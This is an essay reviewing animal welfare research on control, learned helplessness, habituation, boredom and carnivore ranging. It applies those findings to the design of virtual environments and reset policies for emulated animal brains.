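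Of about 150 dogs that had received inescapable shocks by 1969, roughly two-thirds failed to learn to escape later shocks, and the rest learned normally. Psychologists call this failure learned helplessness. The passive dogs were physically able to jump. *Learned Helplessness* (Maier and Seligman, 1976) mentions that a dog that had sat through repeated shocks would often jump across the box at the end of the session if someone opened a door on the far side.

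Having control first can protect a dog from learned helplessness. In a second experiment, Seligman and Maier gave nine dogs ten trials of escapable shock in the shuttle box before the inescapable shocks in the hammock. These dogs pressed the useless panels in the hammock more than other dogs did, and they later escaped about as well as dogs that had never had inescapable shocks. Another nine dogs spent the same time in the shuttle box with shocks they could not end, and they were not protected.

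Other researchers have since found similar effects in many species. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) exposed people to inescapable noise or unsolvable problems, and both made them worse at solving anagrams and at escaping from noise. This suggests that an emulated person given only impossible tasks might be harmed even without feeling pain. *Inescapable Stress Changes Walking Behavior in Flies* reports that flies that could not control a series of heat pulses were slower to escape heat afterwards, walked less and learned badly for a while. But not every animal becomes helpless. *Sex-Specific Brain Transcriptional Signatures in Human MDD* cites an experiment in which only 22% of mice did.

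### How the theory was turned round

Seligman and Maier originally thought that the yoked dogs had learned that the shock was equally likely to stop whatever they did. A dog that expected this to remain true would have little reason to try to escape. It would also be slow to notice when an action did work, which might be why some dogs jumped the barrier and ended the shock, but then endured the next one.

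Some of the evidence did not fit the theory well. In most experiments the effect wore off within two or three days, which is odd for something an animal has learned. (Five of the six helpless dogs in the 1967 experiment still failed a week later, but they had already failed once in the same box.) Inescapable shock also made animals eat less, sleep badly and avoid company, and it is not obvious why a belief about shocks would have these effects.

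Maier and Seligman reversed their explanation in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016). They now think that passivity is the default response to prolonged harm, and that animals have to learn that they are in control. Such harm strongly activates the dorsal raphe nucleus, a cluster of cells in the brainstem that sends serotonin to regions involved in fear and flight. Afterwards these cells overreact for a few days, about as long as the helplessness lasts. In rats the cluster has only some 30,000 neurons, and it lacks the inputs needed to detect whether an action ended a shock. The medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, seems to detect control and then inhibit the dorsal raphe.

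The key experiment is by Amat, Baratta and colleagues (2005), in *Medial prefrontal cortex determines how stressor controllability affects behavior*. They gave pairs of rats identical tail shocks. One rat in each pair could end the shocks for both by turning a wheel, while the other, the yoked rat, had no control. Before the session, they used a drug to switch off the medial prefrontal cortex in some of the rats. Rats with control that received the drug learned to turn the wheel as well as the others, but having control no longer protected them. Their dorsal raphe was as active as in the yoked rats, and they later did as badly in a shuttle box. Switching off the area that assesses control had no effect on the yoked rats, although it might have been expected to help them if a sense of helplessness caused the harm.

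Baratta and colleagues also describe the opposite experiment, in which the researchers stimulated the medial prefrontal cortex during inescapable shocks. The rats later escaped normally, although they had never had any control.

The protection can last for weeks. In *Previous Experience with Behavioral Control over Stress*, Amat, Paul and colleagues (2006) gave rats a session of shocks they could end, then a session of inescapable shocks in different apparatus a week later. The earlier control kept the dorsal raphe fairly inactive during the second session, but not if the prefrontal cortex had been switched off during the first. Blocking protein production in the prefrontal cortex during the first session also prevented the rats from becoming resistant to helplessness, which suggests that what they learned has to be stored there. In another experiment, control in adolescence still protected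 rats 56 days later, when they were adults.

All this work used male rats. Female rats learn to turn the wheel just as well, but Baratta and colleagues found that having control does not protect them. This is likely because the females mostly used the brain's habit circuit. In habit learning, a familiar cue triggers the action and the result hardly matters, whereas in goal-directed learning the brain tracks whether the result depends on the action. When the researchers blocked some of the dopamine receptors in the females' prefrontal cortex, the females shifted towards goal-directed learning and control began to protect them. A working lever may therefore do an animal little good if the animal comes to press it automatically.

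Control also doesn't prevent some of the harm. Rats release as much stress hormone during shocks they can end as during shocks they can't, and they lose interest in sugar water and running wheels either way.

According to the original theory, an animal might learn to be helpless in any environment that didn't respond to its actions, and Maier and Seligman predicted that free food would interfere with later learning much as shocks did. According to the revised theory, prolonged harm causes the passivity, so an environment that was merely dull and unresponsive might not produce it. The shock experiments alone therefore don't show that an animal in an otherwise comfortable cage needs control.

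### Control over food, water and light

A few experiments have tested control without shocks. In 1973 Justin Joffe, Richard Rawson and James Mulick reported in *Science* on rats raised in cages where they pressed levers to get food and water and to control the lights. Yoked rats got the same food, water and lighting, but the first group's lever presses determined when. The rats with working levers were less fearful than the yoked rats in an unfamiliar open arena.

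A similar experiment two years earlier had mixed results. Vasiljkovich (1971), in *Emotionality and Intelligence in the Hooded Rat*, a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, kept 24 young rats in four pairs of cages for between 20 and 50 days. In each pair, three rats could press levers for food and water, and three yoked rats depended on what the others did. The rats with control were less fearful than the yoked rats in two pairs of cages, no different in one and more fearful in the other. She blamed the latter two results on unused cages and building noise. She also found no difference in problem-solving. Since three rats shared each set of levers, it is safer to count cages than rats, and two successes out of four are very weak evidence that control reduces fear.

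The evidence from monkeys is somewhat better. For *Control and early socioemotional development*, Mineka, Gunnar and Champoux (1986) raised infant rhesus monkeys in groups of four. Two of the groups had devices they could operate for rewards. Yoked monkeys had the same devices, disconnected, and received a reward whenever the monkeys with working devices earned one. The monkeys with control were later less afraid of a mechanical toy robot and explored an unfamiliar playroom more. However, the 20 monkeys formed only five groups, and monkeys that grow up together influence each other, so one unusually bold group could have affected the result.

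Roma, Champoux and Suomi (2006), in *Environmental Control, Social Context, and Individual Differences in Behavioral and Cortisol Responses*, gave infant monkeys control over only their food treats for 12 weeks. Baseline levels of the stress hormone cortisol did not differ between monkeys that earned their treats and yoked monkeys. The study had only 12 monkeys, so it could easily have missed a difference. Control over treats may also be too small a part of a monkey's life to change cortisol levels.

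Whether animals want control is a separate question. The Refinement Database, a catalogue of research on animal housing, lists a 1970 experiment by Carder and Berkowitz in which rats preferred earning their food to getting it free if the work was light, and a 1973 experiment in which most of the rats preferred free food. Rats may like a little work for its own sake, or they may be checking that the lever still works.

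### Choice and control in zoos

Zoos have taken up the idea enthusiastically. Rose and Lewton (2025), in *Key concepts for enhancing zoo animal welfare*, list six principles: choice, control, coping, comfort, challenge and compassion. However, Rust, Clegg and Fernandez (2024), in *The voice of choice*, reviewed the research and complained that people widely use the phrase "choice and control" but have done little to measure whether choice improves welfare.

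In 2005 Megan Owen and colleagues reported that two giant pandas were less agitated, and had less cortisol in their urine, when they could leave their exhibit for an off-exhibit room whenever they liked. But the open door also gave them more space and somewhere to hide. To isolate the effect of choice, the zoo would have needed other pandas whose doors opened and closed according to the first pair's movements, and few zoos have enough pandas for that.

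Laboratories have paid the idea less attention. Ratuski and Weary found that only three of the 29 reviews they compared listed choice or control as a goal. They favour giving rodents more agency, meaning the ability to make choices and affect their surroundings, whether or not the activity is natural. They mention that researchers taught rats to drive a small car, and that the training seemed to work as enrichment. If Ratuski and Weary are right, a virtual environment need not copy nature exactly to give an emulated animal worthwhile control.

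### Two ways to measure control

Maier and Seligman's 1976 definition compares how likely an outcome is when the animal performs an action with how likely it is when the animal doesn't. The animal has control if the two probabilities differ, and the size of the difference gives a simple measure:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{action}) - P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{no action})$$

Suppose an emulated mouse can press a lever to turn off a bright light. The light goes out within ten seconds 90% of the time when the mouse presses the lever, and 15% of the time when it does not. Then $\Delta P$ is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. For a yoked mouse, both probabilities are the same and $\Delta P$ is zero. A negative value also means control, since the mouse can get the outcome more often by not pressing.

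Generous care can also reduce $\Delta P$. If the software always supplies food, the mouse never goes hungry, but both probabilities are 1, so it has no control over whether it eats.

$\Delta P$ covers one action and one outcome. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a broader measure in 2005, called empowerment. It is the maximum amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into its later sensations:

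$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S)$$

Here $A$ is the agent's action and $S$ is what it senses afterwards. Their mutual information, $I(A;S)$, measures how much the sensation reveals about the action. The maximum is over all probability distributions the agent could use to choose its action.

Imagine that turning left always shows the mouse a tree and turning right always shows it a pond. The view then reveals exactly which way the mouse turned, and its empowerment is one bit. Now suppose that each action misfires 10% of the time and gives the other view. The mouse's empowerment becomes

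$$1 + 0.9\log_2 0.9 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

so a fairly small fault removes almost half of it. If the actions misfire half the time, the view says nothing about what the mouse did, and its empowerment is zero.

Neither measure reflects whether the animal cares about the outcome. A lever that reliably changes the wallpaper has a $\Delta P$ of 1. A panel offering a thousand wallpapers would give nearly 10 bits of empowerment, while a switch that ended severe pain would give at most one. A sensible standard would therefore combine these measures with demand tests, so that it counts control over things the animal will work for.

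The measures also describe the environment and the animal's senses, so they do not show whether its brain has detected that it has control. Amat's rats with a disabled prefrontal cortex had as much control as any of the others but did not benefit from it.

### What an agency requirement would contain

The case for requiring control in virtual environments rests on strong evidence about severe harm, at least in male rats and dogs, and weaker evidence about ordinary life. Control is easy to provide in software, and leaving it out could be harmful if the weaker evidence holds up. A reasonable requirement would cover how reliably the environment responds, whether the emulation can get away from what it dislikes, and whether its surroundings are a live simulation.

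The emulation's actions should have consistent effects that come soon enough for it to connect the two. Maier and Seligman describe a test in which running across a box ended a shock only after three seconds. Inexperienced rats learned this, but rats with a history of inescapable shock did not. An emulation copied from an animal with such a history might have the same difficulty. The delay should be measured in subjective time, the time that passes for the emulated brain. If the brain runs 100 times faster than real time and the software takes 50 milliseconds to update the surroundings, the emulation waits five subjective seconds to see its paw move.

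The emulation also needs a way to end or avoid unpleasant input, such as a dark burrow for a gerbil. Providing an escape route may not be enough, because a helpless animal may never try it. Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968), in *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, got helpless dogs to recover by repeatedly making them perform the escape response. An operator should therefore check that the emulation uses the escape route, and guide it there if it doesn't. Having an escape route also wouldn't justify adding something painful, since controllable shocks raise stress hormones as much as uncontrollable ones.

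Finally, an emulation's surroundings should not be a recording. Playing back one emulation's sensory input to other copies would save the computing power needed to simulate the surroundings again, but it would make those copies yoked controls. Each would see a body moving and food arriving according to what the first emulation had done, and could change none of it. A yoked experiment on real animals needs special equipment, but someone could set one up for thousands of emulations without realising it.

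Such a requirement would help an emulation less if its connections were fixed, so that it could not learn. When rats were given shocks they could end, blocking the receptors needed for learning in one part of the striatum during the shocks removed the benefit of control. Such an emulation might still benefit from actions whose effects the original animal already knew, but probably not from a new lever.

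### Whether an illusion of control would be enough

Real control might be unnecessary if protection depends on what the prefrontal cortex detects. Stimulating this region protected rats that had no control. In 1970, James Geer, Gerald Davison and Robert Gatchel told some volunteers that they could shorten electric shocks by reacting quickly. The shocks became shorter for everybody, whatever they did, but the volunteers who believed they were responsible showed smaller stress responses in their skin.

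Suppose an operator saves an emulation, runs it for an hour, then restores the saved version and plays back the same hour of sensory input. If the software contains no randomness, the restored copy will do exactly what the emulation did the first time, and its environment will seem to respond to its actions. Its brain activity will be the same as when it had control.

Such an illusion is fragile, however. Any small difference would lead the copy to turn left when the recording turned right, and from then on the recording would no longer fit its actions. An illusion also gives the animal only the benefits of feeling in control. A gerbil that wrongly believes it can turn off a bright light is still exposed to it. Stimulating an emulation's prefrontal cortex to make bad surroundings tolerable would be much like operating on a horse to stop it crib-biting. An illusion might be kinder than nothing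 during a short, unavoidable procedure. As a permanent arrangement, it would mainly save the operator from providing real control, which takes few resources.

### Whether control can be a burden

Control can also mean work and responsibility. In the 1950s, Joseph Brady and colleagues put pairs of monkeys in restraining chairs and let one of each pair press a lever to prevent shocks to both. The "executive" monkeys developed ulcers and their yoked partners did not. But Brady had chosen the monkeys that pressed fastest as the executives, and they may already have been more prone to ulcers. When Jay Weiss assigned rats to the two roles at random, the yoked rats generally had more ulcers. Rats with control did badly mainly when they had to work very hard or got little sign that their efforts had succeeded.

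Having many options can also tire people. In 2000 Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper reported that shoppers were much less likely to buy jam after seeing 24 kinds than after seeing six. Attempts to replicate this have had mixed results, and a 2010 analysis of 50 experiments found an average effect close to zero. The effect seems to depend on how hard the options are to compare, so a gerbil choosing between a burrow and open ground is unlikely to find the decision difficult.

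The better-supported worry is therefore effort, which a designer can largely avoid. The emulation should get enough food, water and rest without having to earn them, an arrangement most of the rats in the 1973 experiment would presumably have preferred. It could then work for extra or better food if it wanted to, and choose its own light, temperature and company. An emulated mouse that had to press a lever all night to stay alive would have a great deal of control, but might well be worse off than one given food freely.

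## Habituation and the need for new things

An animal can lose interest even in something it controls. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* describes an experiment in which animals could switch on a light for five seconds by poking their snouts into a hole. They did so even though the light brought no other reward. They poked most often in the first six minutes of each half-hour session, then slowed down, although the switch still worked.

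Habituation is the decline of a response to something met repeatedly without consequence. It is usually useful, because a rabbit that bolted from every passing train would have little time to eat. But it also makes toys dull, so a cage that is furnished once and never changed may provide much less enrichment than its contents suggest.

### What brings a response back

A habituated response can return if the stimulus changes, if it goes away for a while, or if the animal meets it somewhere else. Qi, Treloar and colleagues (2026) tested all three in mice in *Environmental Context Modulates Habituation of Visually Evoked Defensive Behavior*. They put each mouse in a box with a screen overhead and moved a black disk slowly across the screen, like a bird of prey. Inexperienced mice froze in 92.5% of trials. Other mice first saw the disk 130 times in nine minutes, faintly at first and then more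 clearly, and froze in only 30.1% of trials.

A week's absence made no significant difference, and neither did sending the disk across at right angles to its old path. Changing the box did make a difference. One version had patterned walls, and the other had bare walls and bubble wrap on the floor. Mice that had got used to the disk in one version froze about as often as inexperienced mice when they saw it in the other. They mostly stopped freezing when they returned to the first, so they had evidently not forgotten the disk.

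The groups were small, and in other experiments habituation has only sometimes depended on the surroundings. Still, it is hard to predict which changes an animal will treat as new. A designer might well have expected the disk's new path to matter more than the bubble wrap.

### Toys that come and go

Interest in toys seems to recover more easily than the mice's fear did. In *Keeping Environmental Enrichment Enriching*, Kuczaj, Lacinak and colleagues (2002) gave toys to 16 animals of ten species at two American marine parks. A polar bear got a tractor tyre, and a cockatoo got a rope with plastic beads. Each animal first had its toy for two one-hour sessions, three days apart. About three weeks later, it got the same toy for another two hours in total, split into 15 sessions of 1 to 15 minutes spread irregularly over two weeks. An observer noted once a minute whether the animal was touching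 the toy.

In the long sessions, interest fell within the first hour. It partly recovered over the three-day gap, and after three weeks the animals touched the toys about as much as when the toys were new. In the short sessions, interest stayed high, and 13 of the 16 animals touched their toys more often overall. The walrus mostly ignored its barrel on both schedules, while one otter played a lot on both.

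Kuczaj and colleagues recommend variable schedules, but their short sessions averaged only eight minutes. An animal that tires of a toy after 15 minutes would do better with short sessions even at the same time every day, so the experiment is better evidence for taking toys away than for taking them away on an irregular schedule. The short sessions also came last for every animal, which probably weakened their effect because the toy was familiar by then.

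Pigs on a Brazilian farm did not use objects significantly more when the objects were periodically taken away. In *Behavior of Pigs Reared in Enriched Environment*, Machado, Caldara and colleagues (2017) hung plastic pipes with chewable tubing in the pens. Pigs that always had the pipes spent 9.7% of the observed time on them, compared with 12.0% when the researchers removed the pipes every afternoon and returned them in the morning, and 9.1% when they provided them on alternate days. None of these differences was significant. Alternating banana and rum scents did not increase use either.

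One night may be too short a break, since the marine animals had only partly recovered after three days. The figure for alternate days is an average over six days. If that includes the days without pipes, the pigs' use on days with pipes was about twice that figure. Each schedule had only one pen of 46 pigs, so any difference between pens could have hidden an effect.

Longer studies show that a falling count does not always mean boredom:

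- *Behavioural Engagement of Holstein Friesian Dairy Cattle with Different Mounting Techniques* reports that cows visited salt licks less often in the fourth week than in the first, but ate about 5 kg more salt. They may have made fewer, longer visits.
- In *Evaluation of the Impact of Behavioral Opportunities on Four Zoo-Housed Aardvarks*, the use of enrichment did not decline overall in eight weeks. The aardvarks went to their slow feeders less often by the end, but spent more of their time using them.
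- According to *Early-life environmental enrichment promotes positive animal welfare for juvenile Atlantic salmon*, 47.9% of the fish were under the enrichment in the first week and 41.8% in the second, and the decline continued. These salmon also recovered faster than others from the sight of a strange object, so perhaps they just needed less cover.

### Why food holds interest longer

*Maximizing the Effectiveness of Environmental Enrichment* (Tarou and Bashaw, 2007) distinguishes enrichment that brings an outside reward, such as food or company, from enrichment where the activity is its own reward. An animal investigates a new ball because it is new, so its interest fades as the ball becomes familiar. A puzzle feeder may become just as familiar, but the animal still has a reason to use it when it gets hungry again each day. Tarou and Bashaw therefore expect devices that deliver outside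 rewards, such as the aardvarks' slow feeders, to change behaviour more and for longer. This fits Duncan and Pillay's finding that feeding enrichment helped primates more than toys did.

Tarou and Bashaw also suggest ways to slow the decline. Keepers should make objects without a reward differ more from their surroundings and present them less often. With devices that give food, keepers can improve the food or make it harder to get, and should avoid offering the device just after a meal. They should also remove the device once it is empty, because an animal that keeps trying an empty feeder learns that trying is useless. Tarou and Bashaw present most of this as predictions that still need testing.

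Feeding enrichment has to suit the animal's diet. In *Functionally Relevant Feeding Enrichment*, Pang, Man and Fernandez (2026) put buckets of nectar next to the usual feeding bowls in an Australian aviary. The rainbow lorikeets, which live mainly on nectar, used the buckets and went to their bowls less, while the regent parrots, which mostly eat seeds, showed no significant change. Enrichment can also be too hard to use. Machado and colleagues found that pigs explored more when an object released popcorn, but warn that a harder version may discourage them.

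In an emulation, this depends on what the engineers have modelled. A puzzle feeder will not keep an emulated parrot interested if the parrot never gets hungry.

### Bored mink

If animals get used to everything in a cage that never changes, they may end up bored. People use the word freely about caged animals, but until fairly recently nobody had a good way of testing it. Meagher and Mason (2012), in *Environmental Enrichment Reduces Signs of Boredom in Caged Mink*, worked out how boredom would differ from two other states that a dull cage might cause. These were apathy, a general lack of interest, and anhedonia, a reduced capacity for pleasure that is common in depression. They predicted the following levels of interest:

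| State | Unpleasant things | Neutral things | Rewarding things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apathy | Low | Low | Low |
| Anhedonia | Normal | Low | Low |
| Boredom | High | High | High |

The researchers tested 29 mink. For about seven months, 16 had lived in plain wire cages and 13 in similar cages with a tunnel to a second, larger one. The second cage held running water, shelves and toys, and the researchers added new objects every month. They then presented ten things to the mink, one at a time. Some were unpleasant, such as a puff of air and the glove used to handle the mink. Others were neutral, such as a maraca and a scented candle, or rewarding, such as a moving toothbrush, which mink love to chase.

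The mink from plain cages touched all three kinds of thing sooner. They also spent longer looking at and touching them, though when the researchers analysed each kind separately, the difference was significant only for the neutral ones. They ate more treats, but this difference was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests. Meagher and Mason conclude that the mink were bored, but acknowledge that they cannot be certain the experience resembles human boredom.

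Several other explanations fit the results poorly. Hunger could explain the interest in treats, but both groups ate about the same amount of their ordinary food. Chronic stress can make an animal more eager for rewards, but it would not make the animal hurry to touch the glove. The two groups also showed similar signs of fear, and fear should in any case have slowed the mink from plain cages.

It is harder to rule out that the enriched mink were used to new things. *Environmental enrichment promotes adaptive responding during tests of behavioral regulation* reports that enriched rats reacted less to mild new stimuli and habituated to them faster, probably because they had already encountered so many toys. *The systemic effects of the enriched environment on the conditioned fear reaction* cites other rat experiments with similar results. Being used to new things could explain why the mink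 differed most clearly in their responses to neutral objects. It is a less convincing explanation for their responses to the handling glove, which doesn't much resemble a toy.

The enriched mink may also have been busy with other things. The researchers sounded a signal to call them back from the second cage, and did not run the test if a mink refused to come. The mink without enrichment may have responded more because they had less to do, without being unhappy about it.

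A demand test could help show whether the plain cage is unpleasant. If mink are bored in the way people are, they should work to reach almost anything, perhaps even an air puff. People can behave this way. In 2014 Timothy Wilson and colleagues left volunteers alone for 15 minutes with a button that gave them an electric shock. Although all had said they would pay to avoid the shock, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women pressed the button at least once.

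Meagher and Mason also asked which everyday behaviours go with boredom. Mink that spent more time lying awake tended to show more interest in the test objects, and mink that paced more tended to show less, but none of these correlations remained significant after correction for multiple tests. If the correlations are real, mink that lie awake in the nest-box may be more bored than mink that pace. Pacing may relieve boredom, which would fit Mason and Latham's idea of "do-it-yourself enrichment".

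### When new things are unwelcome

A mink's eagerness to investigate an air puff doesn't prove that air puffs are good for it. Constant change could be worse than monotony, because many animals are afraid of new objects, and rearranging their enclosure every day may leave them with nowhere familiar to retreat to.

Groneberg and colleagues describe two experiments in which novelty added little. Abou-Ismail and Mendl gave some rats several copies of one new item each week, and others the same mix of different items for weeks. The rats with the unchanging mix did better on measures of welfare, so variety may matter more than novelty. In the other experiment, mice preferred a cage with extra enrichment, but whether the enrichment changed made no difference to their preference.

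Objects can also stay useful without being replaced. *Environmental enrichment causes a global potentiation of neuronal responses across stimulus complexity* reports that the sensory cortex of enriched rodents responded more strongly to touch even though nobody had changed their objects. When the experimenters cleaned the cages, they dug up objects that had sunk into the bedding, and this may have been enough to renew the animals' interest.

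Familiar things can help an animal cope with unfamiliar ones. In *The effects of handling on mouse behavior*, people picked up mice in cupped hands, a small hut or a tunnel. On the first day, mice interacted more with the person if the hut or tunnel was the kind they had at home.

Unpredictable events are a separate problem. In a 2007 review, Lois Bassett and Hannah Buchanan-Smith distinguished two kinds of predictability. An event can come at regular times, or at any time but after a reliable signal. A zoo that feeds its monkeys at irregular hours could ring a bell just before each meal, which would keep some variety in the day without making the monkeys guess whether each footstep means food.

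Signals matter even more for unpleasant events. In 1970 Jay Weiss found that rats developed fewer stomach ulcers when a tone preceded each electric shock than when the same shocks came without warning. One explanation is that the warned rats could relax whenever there was no tone, while the others could never tell when they were safe.

The best arrangement is probably a stable home with something new outside it. The animal keeps the same nest in the same place, and new objects appear where it can approach or avoid them. Timid and bold animals can then each choose how much novelty they encounter. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. *Control and complexity in novel object enrichment* points out that most experiments on control have dealt with punishment, even though keepers widely recommend giving animals control over their surroundings.

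### Renewal in subjective time

An emulation that could not learn would hardly habituate, and Eon's fly would presumably head for the same slice of banana for ever. An emulation that does learn will need renewal at a rate that suits its brain. Suppose that interest in an object keeps 70% of its level at each daily exposure. After $n$ days it is

$$I_n = I_0 \times 0.7^n$$

and since $0.7^4 \approx 0.24$, it falls below a quarter of its starting level after four. The 70% is only an illustration. At 90% a day the same fall would take 14 days, and some of Kuczaj's animals lost interest in under an hour. An operator would have to measure the rate for each kind of animal and object.

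Habituation depends on subjective time. An emulation running at 50 times normal speed experiences four days in 96 ÷ 50 = 1.92 hours of clock time, or about 1 hour 55 minutes. The table shows the same conversion for other speeds, and what the emulation would experience if the operator changed its surroundings once every clock day.

| Speed of the brain | Clock time for four subjective days | Subjective time between daily changes |
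|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of normal | 40 days | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| Normal | 4 days | 1 day |
| 50 times normal | 1 hour 55 minutes | 50 days |
| 1,000 times normal | 5 minutes 46 seconds | 2.7 years |

A daily routine that would suit a real mouse could therefore be far too slow for an emulated one, or so fast that no object stayed in place for an afternoon of its time. If an operator left an emulation running at 50 times real speed over a weekend, from six on Friday evening until eight on Monday morning, it would spend 129 days of its time with the same objects. The software should make the changes automatically, on a schedule tied to the emulation's clock.

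An emulated animal might need only a small set of objects, used in rotation. If each object stays for four days and must then be removed for three weeks before it becomes interesting again, roughly as with Kuczaj's toys, seven objects are enough. Each is away for 24 days while the other six are used. At 50 times normal speed, the whole cycle takes about thirteen and a half hours of real time. However, real animals usually habituate faster each time the same object returns, so the operator would eventually have to replace some of the seven.

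*Environmental enrichment factors associated with the activity level of bottlenose dolphins* provides some support for rotation. Dolphins were more active where keepers rotated many types of enrichment and offered each type on roughly a quarter to a half of the days in a month. This is only a correlation, and more active dolphins are not always happier.

### Endless rooms that are all the same

Software can generate endless new surroundings, but they may be only trivially new. The game designer Kate Compton pointed out that a program could easily produce 10,000 bowls of oatmeal, each with its oats arranged differently, and people would just see a lot of oatmeal. An emulated mouse that entered a different room every day might similarly find that only the wallpaper changed.

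Making the rooms more random would not solve this. A screen of flickering static never repeats itself, but an animal can learn nothing from it. In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a curious machine for improving its predictions, and not merely for being surprised. If $e_1$ is the average error of its predictions on the first visit to a place and $e_n$ the error on visit $n$, its progress is

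$$L = e_1 - e_n$$

Learning progress is the fall in a machine's prediction error over repeated visits. The error might stay at 0.1 for a bare room the machine already knows and at 0.9 for static, so progress is zero in both cases. For a maze it can learn, the error might fall from 0.9 to 0.3, which is progress of 0.6. Progress may be a better guide to useful novelty than a count of rooms, although nobody has shown that animals need this kind of progress.

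A simpler check is to watch how quickly the emulation loses interest in its surroundings. An operator could send one copy back to the same room every day and another to a newly generated room each time. If the second copy loses interest as fast as the first, the generator is changing only superficial details.

### Erasing the memory

An operator could also avoid the need for new things by making the emulation forget the old ones. The software would save the emulation's state one morning and restore it every subjective night, which would undo the habituation completely and make the same ball new again each day. If that day was good, every later day would be just as good, and no frustration or stress could build up over months.

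But a reset removes only harm that depends on memory. A gerbil without a burrow wants one on the first day, and it would want one again after every reset. Patients given midazolam, a sedative that interferes with forming memories, may wince or cry out during a procedure and remember nothing later, but few people would conclude that the procedure didn't hurt.

A reset also restores the saved state, even if the emulation was already bored when it was saved. An emulation saved after a month in an empty room and reset every night would wake up bored every morning. It would also lose any benefits it had gained from its surroundings since the save, such as new connections in the brain or the lasting protection that experience of control gave Amat's rats. Resets would also erase useful habituation. Qi's mice learned in nine minutes to stop freezing at a harmless disk, and an emulated mouse that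 forgot this every night would be frightened again each day.

Resets would also hide evidence of bad surroundings. A stereotypy usually takes weeks to develop, so an emulation that never lived more than a day past its saved state would probably never develop one, however bad its surroundings were. An inspector therefore couldn't rely on looking for pacing, and would have to look at how the emulation behaved within the day and how often the operator had made it live that day again.

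## Natural ranging, brain size and the amount of space

How much novelty an animal needs may depend on how its species lives in the wild. In zoos, fewer than 26% of red fox cubs die in their first year, compared with over half of polar bear cubs, and many adult polar bears pace for hours a day. Biologists have compared species like these to try to work out what captive animals are missing, and whether it is mainly space.

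### Comparing species

*Feeding, mating and animal wellbeing* (Mellor and Mason, 2023) discusses the usual tool, the phylogenetic comparative method. Researchers collect the same measure of welfare for many captive species, then test which features of each species' life in the wild predict it. They must allow for shared ancestry, because related species are not independent cases. Lions, tigers, leopards and jaguars might all pace a lot because they inherited the same temperament from one ancestor. If they also all have large ranges, a simple comparison with four kinds of fox would treat one evolutionary coincidence as four separate cases linking range size to pacing.

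One solution is to compare differences between relatives. For two closely related species $i$ and $j$, the researcher calculates

$$u_x = \frac{x_i - x_j}{\sqrt{v_i + v_j}}, \qquad u_y = \frac{y_i - y_j}{\sqrt{v_i + v_j}}$$

where $x$ is range size, $y$ is time spent pacing, and $v$ measures how long each species has been evolving separately. Dividing by the square root allows for the fact that species that split long ago have had longer to become different. The researcher repeats this throughout the family tree and tests whether larger differences in range go with larger differences in pacing.

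### Clubb and Mason's carnivores

In 2003 Ros Clubb and Georgia Mason, then at Oxford, applied the method to the Carnivora, the order that includes cats, dogs, bears and mink. They gathered data on 33 species (press reports said 35) from more than 1,000 scientific articles. They measured how much time the animals spent on stereotypies and what share of infants died within 30 days. According to CBS News, the data on deaths covered more than 500 zoos and the data on pacing covered 42. Many people assumed that these animals paced because they could not hunt. Clubb and Mason compared the zoo data with field data on home range, daily travel, foraging and hunting.

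Hunting and foraging predicted neither stereotypy nor infant deaths. Stereotypy was more common in species that travel far each day in the wild, and in those that are both large and wide-ranging. Infant deaths were higher in species that travel far, have large ranges or defend territories. Clubb and Mason concluded that zoos should either fundamentally improve how they keep wide-ranging carnivores or stop keeping them.

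Polar bears did worst, spending 25% of their time pacing and losing 65% of their infants. The Associated Press (2003) gave their natural range as about 31,000 square miles (80,000 km²) and a typical enclosure as a millionth of that, which would be eight hectares, about 100 times the size of the polar bear yards at Brookfield Zoo near Chicago. Scientific American's *Zoo Life Problematic for Peripatetic Carnivores* more plausibly says a millionth of the *minimum* range. The average range is about 100 million times the size of an 800 m² yard.

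The infant deaths are harder to interpret because the study did not compare them with deaths in the wild. In more recent figures, first-year mortality among polar bears is 51.7% in zoos and an estimated 45% in the wild, so captivity may account for only a small part of these deaths.

### From range size to roaming

Two later studies, both with Mason as a co-author, changed the explanation. Kroshko, Clubb and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypic route-tracing in captive Carnivora is predicted by species-typical home range sizes*, added ten years of observations but kept only the 23 species with data on at least five stereotypic animals. Species with large ranges again spent more time pacing or tracing other fixed routes. Daily travel distance no longer predicted this behaviour once the researchers controlled for range size. They could not replicate the link with infant deaths, despite records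 of over 25,000 births.

They also found a new risk factor, how far a species chases its prey, though this result seems to be based on about five species. Brain size was not a predictor.

Bandeli, Mellor and colleagues (2023), in *The welfare problems of wide-ranging Carnivora reflect naturally itinerant lifestyles*, asked what it is about having a large range that causes trouble. They tested 12 possibilities, including body size, metabolism, predators and the size of the hippocampus. The best predictor was the distance a species travels in a day compared with a rough minimum for the distance it travels in a year. They treated the range as a circle of area $A$ and used its circumference as the annual distance, so for a daily distance $d$ the ratio is

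$$\frac{d}{2\sqrt{\pi A}}$$

A range of 100 km² has a circumference of 35.4 km. An animal that walks 3.5 km a day there has a ratio of 0.10, and probably stays in one part of its range for a while before moving to another. An animal that walks 20 km a day has a ratio of 0.56 and could get around most of its range in two days.

| Species | Daily-to-annual ratio | Captivity |
|---|---|---|
| Red fox | 1.17 | Breeds on fur farms, few cub deaths in zoos |
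| Coyote | 0.86 | Should do well, on this theory |
| American mink | 0.36 | Breeds on fur farms |
| Wolf | 0.08 | Should do badly, on this theory |
| Giant panda | 0.04 | Hard to breed |

Range size explained 18% of the variation between species in time spent route-tracing, while the ratio explained 63%, or 44% without polar bears. Once Bandeli and colleagues had included the ratio and removed polar bears, range size explained no further variation. The giant panda shows how the two measures differ, since its range is only 7.6 km² but it uses a very small part of it each day.

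The ratio depends on range size, because the area is in the denominator. Among species with ranges of similar size, those that walk less each day have a lower ratio, so the result means that they tend to pace more. Kroshko and colleagues saw a hint of this in 2016, when the effect of daily distance seemed to reverse after they allowed for range size. This pattern is good evidence against the idea that captive carnivores pace because they need to walk a certain distance.

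It is weaker evidence for what they need instead. Bandeli and colleagues suggest control, novelty or mental challenge, because a roaming animal has to decide when to leave and where to go, and keeps meeting unfamiliar places. But the ratio measures none of these directly. The researchers wanted to count how many dens each species uses in a year, but those data were missing for most species.

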